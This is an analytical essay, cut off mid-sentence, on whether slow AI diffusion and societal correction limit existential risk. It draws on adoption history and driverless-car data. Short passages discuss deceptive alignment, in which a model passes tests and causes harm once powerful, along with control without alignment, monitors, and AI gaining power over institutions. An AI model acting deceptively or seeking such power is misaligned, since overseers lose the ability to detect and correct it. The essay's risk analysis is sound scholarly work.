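# Whether Slow Physical Deployment and Societal Adaptation Limit Existential Risk from Advanced AI

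## The argument that slow deployment makes AI safer

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed a hundred million people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because AI systems act against their developers' intent. Others think this is unlikely. One of their main arguments is that hospitals, factories and governments adopt new technology slowly, which gives people time to see what goes wrong and fix it.

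Much of the dispute depends on the difference between what an AI system can do and what people have it do. Capability is what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Deployment is putting a system to work on real tasks, including inside the company that built it. Diffusion is the spread of its use through a population, an industry or a stock of equipment. A highly capable model can be deployed quickly and still diffuse very slowly. For example, it might pass a medical exam in March, start drafting letters at one clinic in June, and still be absent from most clinics ten years later.

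### Four stages between a model and its effects

The best-known argument that slow deployment makes AI safer comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They divide the path from research to social effects into four stages. Invention is the development of new, more capable AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through society, which may require firms to reorganise and societies to change their norms and laws.

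A review on the law site Jotwell illustrates the scheme with legal work: building the next language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion. One lawyer's decision to try the tool would be adoption.

Each stage has its own delays. A model that succeeds on average may still fail too often to sell as a product. Users need time to change their habits, and organisations need longer (factory owners took decades to gain much from electric power). Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that access is a poor measure of use. They report that almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

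### The argument in four premises

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as the statement of a worldview and do not number their premises. Still, anyone who wants to get from "AI spreads slowly" to "AI probably won't cause an existential catastrophe" needs something close to the following:

1. AI can cause existential harm only if it gains power over physical systems or major institutions.
2. AI gains that power slowly.
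3. Slow deployment produces early failures that people can see and survive.
4. People correct those failures before the harm becomes irreversible.

The conclusion needs all four. If AI gains power slowly but hides its failures, for instance, the extra years don't help much.

The focus on power comes fairly directly from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that rising capability gives AI systems more power, which leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) tend to doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they rely on alignment, meaning methods that make a system act as its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want society to prevent capability from turning into power, while accepting that capability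 will probably keep rising indefinitely. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission if the essay is used as an argument about human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that AI gains power slowly comes largely from high-stakes decisions. In earlier work they collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as criminal risk and child maltreatment prediction. Most of these still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think safety explains much of the lag, and they cite a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody can know yet when a prediction would be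 useful. The episode also fits the premise about early failures, since people found the fault while the tool was still one aid among many.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that organisations generally require a system to do well on minor tasks before they give it consequential ones. The paper applies this to more autonomous systems with the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order too literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a bigger job.

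The argument seems right about clumsy systems but is less convincing about deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well during testing and early use but causes harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it an engineering problem and point out that developers can use AI to detect deception and can examine a system's internals. That may be so, but then the safety comes from the detection methods. Slow deployment gives a deceptive system more tests to pass but doesn't guarantee that it will fail one.

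### The correction-time condition

Correction time is the time people need to notice a harm, find its cause, decide on a remedy and put it into effect. The premise that people correct failures in time holds only if:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to implement < time until the harm is irreversible

Both sides of the inequality start on the day the flawed system goes to work.

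Suppose a company sells an AI controller for regional power grids, and the controller has a hidden flaw that appears only in extreme heat. Once 20 of the country's 40 regions depend on the controller, a heat wave would destroy the national grid beyond repair. Each installation requires new equipment, so the company adds only one region every three months and would reach the twentieth after 60 months. After 6 months, the first heat wave blacks out the few regions that have the controller. Engineers take 4 months to trace the flaw, regulators take 8 months to order a remedy, and the company takes 12 months to replace the equipment. The flaw is therefore fixed after 30 months, 30 months before the controller would have reached the twentieth region.

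Now suppose every region already owns suitable equipment, and the company delivers the controller as a software update to one region a week. The twentieth region joins after a little under five months. Software also speeds up the repair, so assume the last step takes one week instead of 12 months. Noticing, diagnosing and deciding still take 18 months, so the repair comes more than a year too late. The country also doesn't get a small blackout to learn from, because the first heat wave arrives at six months, when more than 20 regions already depend on the controller.

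Slow installation protected the grid in the first case because the harm depended on how many regions used the controller. Slower diffusion does not postpone the deadline when harm doesn't depend on the number of users, as with a single attacker who has a sufficiently destructive tool or a single laboratory that loses control of a sufficiently capable system. The condition also has to hold for every failure that could become existential, because correcting most of them in time is not enough if one exception is final.

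In practice, the time it takes to correct harms varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually trace a harm to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms recommendation algorithms cause and regulators have been slow to act. They also concede that very rapid adoption could prevent regulators from intervening in time, though in April 2025 they knew of no such case in consequential tasks.

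Gabe and Shimi (2026) are more pessimistic. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, they argue that destructive uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones, and that society has lost its ability to absorb such shocks consistently. Their examples include social media and industrially engineered junk food. Neither is an existential threat, but both did visible damage over many years, which counts against the view that time alone leads society to correct such harms.

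### Where the two camps disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. This is their median expectation, and they give no probabilities. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that both benefits and risks arise in deployment, which gives individuals, firms and governments many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems) would change this, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system and better technical design cannot remove them. But they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

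It would be unfair to treat the four premises as their complete case for safety, because they say in the same guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. Slow diffusion supports the economic argument. The safety argument rests mainly on control without alignment, in which people limit what a system can reach, monitor and audit it, and build in fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong.

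Kapoor and Narayanan separate misuse from diffusion even more sharply in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, where they wrote in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They think the danger from misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on society's resilience, meaning its ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. So two of the people most associated with slow diffusion do not rely on it to protect against deliberate attack. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry but saw many bottlenecks in the way, especially for anyone who wants to integrate AI into the economy and get something useful out of it. Someone who only wants to do damage may face fewer of these bottlenecks.

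The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. It published the scenario *AI 2027* in the same month as their essay, and its members answered the essay later in 2025 in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that current estimates of AI's limits would no longer matter.

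The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Few hospitals may use machine learning to predict sepsis, but the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors in 2024 used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The figures are so far apart that the surveys probably counted different things, and neither shows how much weight the doctors gave the answers.

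The AI Futures Project's better argument is that its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and militaries. A laboratory that uses its own model for AI research has expert users, faces little regulation and does not need approval from bodies such as hospital committees. The group grants that robots and factories pose greater barriers, but does not think they are insurmountable.

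The remaining question is whether a very capable system inside a laboratory would gain power outside it. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to help overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think those obstacles would stay in place however capable the system became. This is probably the central disagreement, and evidence from today's systems can't settle it because it concerns much more capable ones.

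The two camps disagree less about control. The AI Futures Project values it while AI is near human level, because it gives people time to find better solutions, but expects it to fail against much more capable systems. Its members compare the two cases to ordinary computer security and espionage. Good passwords stop most criminals, but an intelligence agency also has to worry about whether its own staff work for the enemy.

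### What the two sides agreed in November 2025

In November 2025 the two sides set out eleven points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft. Narayanan and Kapoor signed for *AI as Normal Technology*, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed for *AI 2027*.

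Their most important agreement is about "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, generalise, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that does virtually everything humans can do, only faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, with industries handing over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this to happen, because they think developers can build strong AGI only through long interaction with the real world, which would limit the pace of development.

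Several other points bear on the four premises:

- AI alignment remains unsolved, and on the current trajectory AI systems will stay misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. This weakens any version of the argument in which testing before deployment finds the failures.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making. Here slow acquisition of power is something people have to enforce.
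- Diffusion through the economy is generally good, partly because it teaches people about AI's weaknesses and helps defenders prepare. Neither side wants to keep AI out of use.
- Rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, since secrecy would obstruct oversight and coordination. In terms of correction time, people outside the company could not start noticing.

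They also agreed that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI capability) would probably soon stop separating the best systems from human experts. Yet they agreed that AI might still fail at booking a flight in 2029. They backed transparency, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

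Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the Asterisk article shows that their expectations for later years differed widely. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The AI Futures side has since moved towards earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. That is a narrower milestone than strong AGI, and a company could reach it without installing any new machines in factories.

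## How long new technologies take to spread

The premise that AI gains power slowly rests mostly on the history of other technologies. Bhide argues in *The Boring Truth About AI* that steam engines, aeroplanes, computers and vaccines all developed gradually through the efforts of many people. He thinks experts who compare AI to nuclear annihilation have therefore misunderstood how technology develops. But some technologies spread in a few years and others took half a century, so the strength of this argument depends largely on which of them AI resembles.

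### The S-shaped curve

If you plot the share of people or firms that use a new technology against time, you usually get something like a stretched S. Use grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts come round. The simplest formula for this is the logistic curve:

s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology by time t, t0 is the time when half of them have, and k sets the speed. The curve assumes that people take up a technology when they meet others who already use it. The number of new users each year is then proportional to s × (1 - s), the share who use it times the share who don't yet. Adoption is therefore slow at first, fastest when half of the eventual users have adopted, and slow again near the end.

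On a logistic adoption curve, the time from 10% to 90% adoption depends only on the growth rate k. The ratio of users to non-users is s/(1 - s) = e^(k(t - t0)), which rises 81-fold, from 1/9 at 10% adoption to 9 at 90%. Since the natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, this takes about 4.4/k years, or ten years if k is 0.44 per year and forty if k is 0.11.

Early adoption is a poor guide to later adoption because, as Beck points out in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, innovations that will succeed and innovations that will fail look the same at first. He also gives a small-scale version of the safety argument, in which slow adoption lets a group find the hidden flaw in a new idea.

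### Waiting for old equipment to wear out

The logistic curve describes how the number of people who have decided to adopt a technology grows over time. Long-lived equipment adds another delay, because many people who want the new version already own an old one that works.

The US car fleet, for example, had 289 million light vehicles according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), and owners scrapped about 4.5% of them, or 13 million, a year. Mobility Global's *U.S. VEHICLE SALES UNLIKELY TO REGAIN PRE-PANDEMIC LEVELS THIS DECADE* (2026) forecasts 16.1 million sales for 2026.

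If every new car sold from tomorrow were driverless, and nobody could convert an old one, driverless cars would make up between 5% and 6% of the fleet after a year. If owners kept scrapping 13 million cars a year, all of them human-driven, driverless cars would reach half of the fleet after about 10 years and 90% after almost 20.

That estimate is optimistic, since some of the driverless cars would crash or wear out too. If owners instead scrapped 4.5% of each kind every year, the halfway point would come after about 13 years and the 90% point after about 46. The real figure would probably be nearer the first estimate, because people mostly scrap old cars. Either way, there would be a delay even with perfect technology, willing buyers and no regulation.

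Fleet turnover has also been slowing. *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (aftermarket MATTERS, 2026) puts US scrappage rates between 2015 and 2025 about a fifth below those of the previous 15 years. The average US passenger car was 8.9 years old in 2000 and 14.5 in 2025, according to government data in *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing* (SlashGear, 2026). In the European Union, where governments have long promoted electric cars, only 3.7% of the 256 million cars can charge from the grid, according to the European carmakers' association, as cited in the Hungarian news site Origo's *Brüsszel terve befuccsolt* (2026).

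The fleet calculation depends most on the assumption that nobody can convert an old car. If the cars already on the road had the right cameras and computers, their makers could convert them with a software update, and the age of the fleet would hardly matter. Office work is closer to this case, since the people who might use AI already have laptops and an internet connection. The calculation also counts cars, but counting miles might be better, because a driverless taxi can work most of the day while a private car is parked.

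### Why electric factories took forty years

*The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, gives the standard example of slow diffusion, the electrification of US factories. Edison opened his first central generating station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still accounted for less than 5% of the capacity that drove machinery in US factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. A logistic curve fitted to those two points has a growth rate of about 0.15 per year and takes about 30 years to climb from 10% to 90%.

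David asked why the gains took so long. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but changed little else.

The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to tear down an old one that still made money. Productivity growth in US manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David estimated statistically that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration.

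The forty years therefore include both the fleet problem and a learning problem. Narayanan and Kapoor stress the learning in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, writing that the new layouts gave workers more autonomy and required different hiring and training, which firms could only work out by experiment. They expect AI to need similar reorganisation, which seems reasonable as far as productivity is concerned.

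David's findings are harder to apply to safety. He measured how long owners took to benefit from electricity, but a motor could electrocute a worker as soon as it was installed, even in a badly organised factory. Some harms from AI may similarly require access to the technology but not the reorganisation that makes it profitable.

### Adoption lags across countries

Electrification may have been unusually slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. They define a country's adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its adoption there. Records of first use are often missing, so they inferred the lag from how use grew afterwards.

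The average lag was 45 years, but it varied a great deal between countries and technologies and was shorter for newer technologies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has also found that newer technologies spread faster in US households. Its *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares AI with technologies from electricity to the internet and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history.

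Even apart from the acceleration, the 45-year average is less reassuring than it sounds, because it measures how long a typical country waited for something that people elsewhere already had. That is a good measure of how slowly the benefits of invention reach the world, but an existential catastrophe could begin in the country where the technology first appeared. With AI, the first users often work alongside the inventors.

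### Physical change that went fast

Some physical changes have been much quicker. US carmakers built more than three million cars in 1941. In February 1942 the government stopped civilian car production, and the industry turned to tanks, engines and aircraft. US production of military aircraft rose from about 19,000 in 1941 to about 48,000 in 1942 and 96,000 in 1944.

Even wartime mobilization in the United States took years. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941, and the plant did not reach a rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944. The country also started with a large stock of factories, machine tools and skilled workers, and its government guaranteed orders and banned the production of civilian cars. The speed of physical change therefore seems to be partly a political choice, and a government that felt threatened enough could probably make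 the same choice about AI.

Electric vehicles in China show how fast a new technology can spread in peacetime. Battery-electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles made up 5.4% of sales by China's vehicle makers in 2020 and about 41% in 2024, according to the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers. Annual sales rose from about 1.4 million to 12.9 million. If the share followed a logistic curve towards 100%, the growth rate k would be about 0.62 per year and the climb from 10% to 90% would take about seven years. The government had begun to subsidise electric vehicles in 2009, though, so this rapid growth followed a decade of slow growth.

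China's vehicle fleet went electric more slowly than its new vehicle sales did. The Ministry of Public Security counted 31.4 million electric vehicles at the end of 2024, only 8.9% of the total, so sales figures alone would greatly overstate how far the country had switched to electric vehicles.

Many harms depend on how many machines are affected, not on their share of the fleet. A fault that disabled 31 million vehicles on the same morning would be a national emergency, even if the other 91% still worked.

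### How far AI has spread

Most uses of AI require no new equipment from the user, so access to AI has spread much faster than electric motors did. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million, about a tenth of the world's population, in October 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think such numbers reveal much about diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, they use a different measure for each stage. Benchmarks test the methods, and "uplift" studies test whether a product helps people do their work. Surveys then measure early adoption, and economic indicators show whether society has adapted.

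*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is especially critical of a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far ahead of Facebook, Spotify or Netflix. Facebook was of little use until your friends joined, Spotify began as an invitation-only service, and Netflix charged a subscription. The guide also argues that early growth mostly reflects curious people trying something famous, and adds that ChatGPT had apparently only reached 200 million users a year later. This is a good criticism of the chart, but it describes ChatGPT's growth less well, because its weekly users then quadrupled in 14 months.

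Most people in the US who use generative AI do not use it every day. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people in the US used generative AI in May 2026. Nearly 90% of these users said they used it every week, but only about a quarter said they used it every day, so daily users made up roughly 15% of the population.

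Surveys of AI use at work disagree. Jon Hartley and colleagues found that the share of Americans using it at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September, according to figures from The Economist quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Questionable A.I. Plateau*. Another team, led by Alex Bick, found that 12.1% of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the same team's figures for any use at work have kept rising towards 50%. These results can all be roughly right if many people have started to use AI occasionally but few have come to depend on it.

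The US Census Bureau's figures on firms' use of AI need particular care because the bureau changed its question. It used to ask whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks, so a bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could reasonably answer no. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated in November 2025 that the employment-weighted share of firms answering yes to that question had slipped to 11%.

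The bureau now asks about AI in any business function, and the share was higher as soon as the wording changed. Most of the jump from 11% to 18% reflects changes in the question and the weighting rather than growth in AI use. Use has since grown from 18% to 22% of firms in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*) and the economist Alex Tabarrok (*AI and Employment*).

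Hours of use are probably the best simple measure of how much work AI does, but the data are thin. The study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. The study estimated a gain in labour productivity of less than one percentage point.

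More recent figures are broadly similar. Scenarica's *Three Years to Everywhere* cites a February 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which 69% of firms used AI, executives averaged 1.5 hours a week with it, and more than 80% of firms saw no measurable effect on productivity. The 69% is far above the Census figure, probably because the two surveys reached different kinds of firms.

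Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also seems frustrated by this. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted him calling the pace "surprisingly slow" considering what is possible.

### Cautious and bold adopters

These averages matter less if the boldest adopters determine how quickly AI spreads, as the AI Futures Project expects. The group points out that bold adopters often don't ask for permission.

The AI Futures Project compares two ways for AI to enter a hospital. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted a sepsis prediction tool needed long meetings, a contract worth millions, technicians to connect the tool to its records, and training for its doctors. Today a doctor can paste a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything looks wrong. The hospital never makes a decision, so its caution doesn't slow adoption. The AI Futures Project reports the same pattern among lawyers, citing a 2024 study in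 which use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also reports the pattern in government, citing a survey in which 51% of employees used AI daily or several times a week.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most tasks are mundane even in dangerous professions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that the doctors who told the American Medical Association they used AI included some who used it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion was 12%, only one percentage point higher than the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think even this use is sensible, since an unreliable assistant can still catch mistakes. They also think malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation still prevent most doctors from letting AI replace their judgement.

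They concede that one source of delay has gone. In the 1990s people got used to the internet gradually, as prices fell and they practised at work or at a friend's house. A new AI capability can reach everyone at once, without that period of adjustment, though people may still take years to use it well.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI has less in common with the personal computer than with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. It also argues that surveys of adults miss the AI that companies build into their own software. Both points seem right for consumer software, but they don't show that a hospital will let a model prescribe drugs, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim was mostly about decisions of that kind.

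The survey of lawyers isn't much help either, because it might count both a lawyer who tried a chatbot once and one who files its drafts unread as users. Hours of use, on the other hand, can understate a chatbot's influence, since an official who asks one question and follows the answer may have given it more influence than a clerk who uses it all day. The AI Futures Project suggests that something like this happened in April 2025, when commentators noticed that US tariff rates matched a formula that several leading chatbots recommended. The government denied using AI and the case remains unproven, but it is easy to believe that a single session could matter that much.

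The AI Futures Project's best example of a bold adopter is Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 it updated Grok, the chatbot built into his social network X, and the chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting violent abuse. xAI briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The AI Futures Project treats this as evidence against a world in which fear of small errors holds AI back for decades. The episode also fits the optimistic account fairly well, since the failure was public, survivable and quickly noticed. But it doesn't support the idea that companies release systems widely only after those systems have been shown to work on small tasks.

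The two sides are largely answering different questions. Economic growth depends on typical adopters, because schools, shops, builders and hospitals employ most people and produce most of what they buy. If ten software firms become a hundred times more productive and everyone else doesn't change, the national economy changes much less than the software industry does. Hours of use and the share of ordinary firms that use AI are therefore about the right things to measure for growth, and so far they support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change.

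Existential risk depends much more on a few unusual adopters, including the laboratories that build the most capable systems, militaries, senior officials and people who want to do harm. None of them has to wait for the average person to adopt AI. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in mid-2025, and the AI Futures Project notes that its own scenario had placed this in late 2026. Signing a contract doesn't mean the systems are in use, and a military that wants new weapons still has to build them, whereas a laboratory that wants its model to help with AI research mostly needs computing power it already has.

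The journalist Derek Thompson separates the two questions in the same way. He accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will change the labour market slowly, citing average economic growth and low unemployment, but he is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with him about the size of those dangers and what governments should do, but they also treat misuse separately from diffusion.

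Ordinary adopters still affect existential risk to some extent. A hostile AI system could do less damage in a country whose power stations and banks had not yet connected AI to anything important. If the danger is that people gradually lose influence as AI takes over most jobs and public offices, the typical employer's caution directly delays that loss.

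## What driverless cars show about physical deployment

Driverless cars are probably the best available test of whether AI gains physical power slowly. They need new equipment and usually official permission, and their mistakes can kill people. Engineers have also worked on them for more than twenty years, long enough to see which delays were temporary and which lasted.

### The development loop

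Driverless car companies expand in repeated stages. A company might start in a few mapped neighbourhoods, in dry weather, with an employee behind the wheel. The cars record what happens, engineers use the recordings to improve the software, and the company collects evidence that the new version is safe. It then seeks permission to remove the employee or add a harder kind of road. If it gets permission, it repeats the process in the new conditions.

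In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in a few hours because losing a game harmed no one. The loop for cars took over two decades because safety limited how much bigger each round could be than the last.

Driverless cars gain road experience only in real time, and after a while engineers learn little from ordinary streets and need rare events. Alphabet's driverless car company, Waymo, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). It began offering freeway rides that November, and in April and May 2026 its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones 13 times. Waymo says its cars pass through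 construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). Over those roughly five weeks, that makes about one failure in 27,000 passages. The failure rate on freeways was presumably much higher, since most of those passages were probably on ordinary streets, but a small test fleet could still have missed the problem for a long time.

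Getting permits adds months or years to deployment. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits the vehicle and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permits the passenger service. The CPUC created two pilot programmes in 2018, one for cars with a driver on board and one for cars without. According to its records, it gave General Motors' subsidiary Cruise the first driverless pilot permit in June 2021 and the first permit for a full driverless service in June 2022, seven months after Cruise applied for it. Waymo, though experienced, waited more than six months for approval to serve a much larger part of the state, from 28 January to 14 August 2026, according to CPUC (2026).

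### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

Gathering the safety evidence is, in principle, the slowest step. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do.

Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is F. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 - F)^n, which is almost exactly e^(-Fn) when F is tiny. To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, we want n to be so large that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without killing anyone. Solving for n gives:

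miles needed without a death = -ln(1 - confidence) / death rate

US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. After six years, Google's project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

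This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Extending the method to allow for deaths raises the requirement to about 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two. Kalra and Paddock also considered measuring the death rate to within 20%, which requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. US drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

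Other researchers have criticised this approach. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that estimates in the billions of miles, from RAND and the companies Mobileye and Volvo, relied on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure avoids this problem because it comes from the simpler formula above. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a safety researcher objects that road miles add to confidence engineers already have from design and testing. He thinks the RAND approach is still useful for exposing claims that rest on far too little evidence.

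The formula also assumes the car stays the same from the first mile to the last, but companies update their software frequently. Strictly speaking, miles driven by last year's version are only indirect evidence about this year's.

Waymo's cars have probably driven more than 275 million miles by now. They had driven about 170 million by the spring of 2026, and they drove another 61 million in California alone between April and September. But they have been in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo. The company therefore can't use the simplest version of the calculation, which assumes no fatal crashes. It also reached this distance only by putting thousands of cars on public roads, roughly as Kalra and Paddock predicted at RAND. They concluded that test driving could not settle whether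 the cars were safe before release, and they recommended regulations that could change as evidence came in.

### From the desert races to paid rides

Modern driverless cars descend from races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised in the 2000s. In March 2004 no vehicle finished a course of about 140 miles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one travelled a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. In November 2007 six completed a course through a mock town with other traffic. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its own project in 2009.

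From there it looked as if the hard part was over, and several executives announced dates that they then missed:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Google co-founder Sergey Brin, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: driverless cars for ride-hailing by 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
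| General Motors, 2017: a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019 | Cruise began public driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

Pessimists made mistakes too. In October 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek ran an article arguing that self-driving cars were going nowhere after $100 billion of investment. Less than two years later, Waymo was giving 100,000 paid rides a week.

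In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to run full paid services in San Francisco. Cruise stopped a few months later (Our World in Data, *Track driverless taxi usage in California*), so all growth in the state since then has come from Waymo.

### Growth, and then much less growth

Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold in 22 months, from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, doubling every 6.6 months. Waymo's target was a million a week by the end of 2026, and at that rate it would have reached a million in early October.

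Waymo doesn't seem to have doubled its rides. In December, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* still gave the figure of more than 500,000 from earlier in the year, and Waymo would probably have announced a doubling.

California's figures show the slowdown more clearly because the regulator publishes them every quarter. Waymo gave about 308,000 rides a week there in March 2026, according to trip counts Platform Aeronaut compiled from the filings, and a record of about 357,000 a week in September, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is a rise of only 16% in six months, and at that pace rides would take more than two years to double. If California's share of Waymo's rides didn't change, the national total in September was about 580,000 a week. "Plateau" is therefore slightly too strong, but the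 rapid exponential growth has stopped, at least for now.

Hubbard's report on the third quarter covers more than rides. The table sets his figures beside those for the previous quarter, with a few rates worked out from the same filings:

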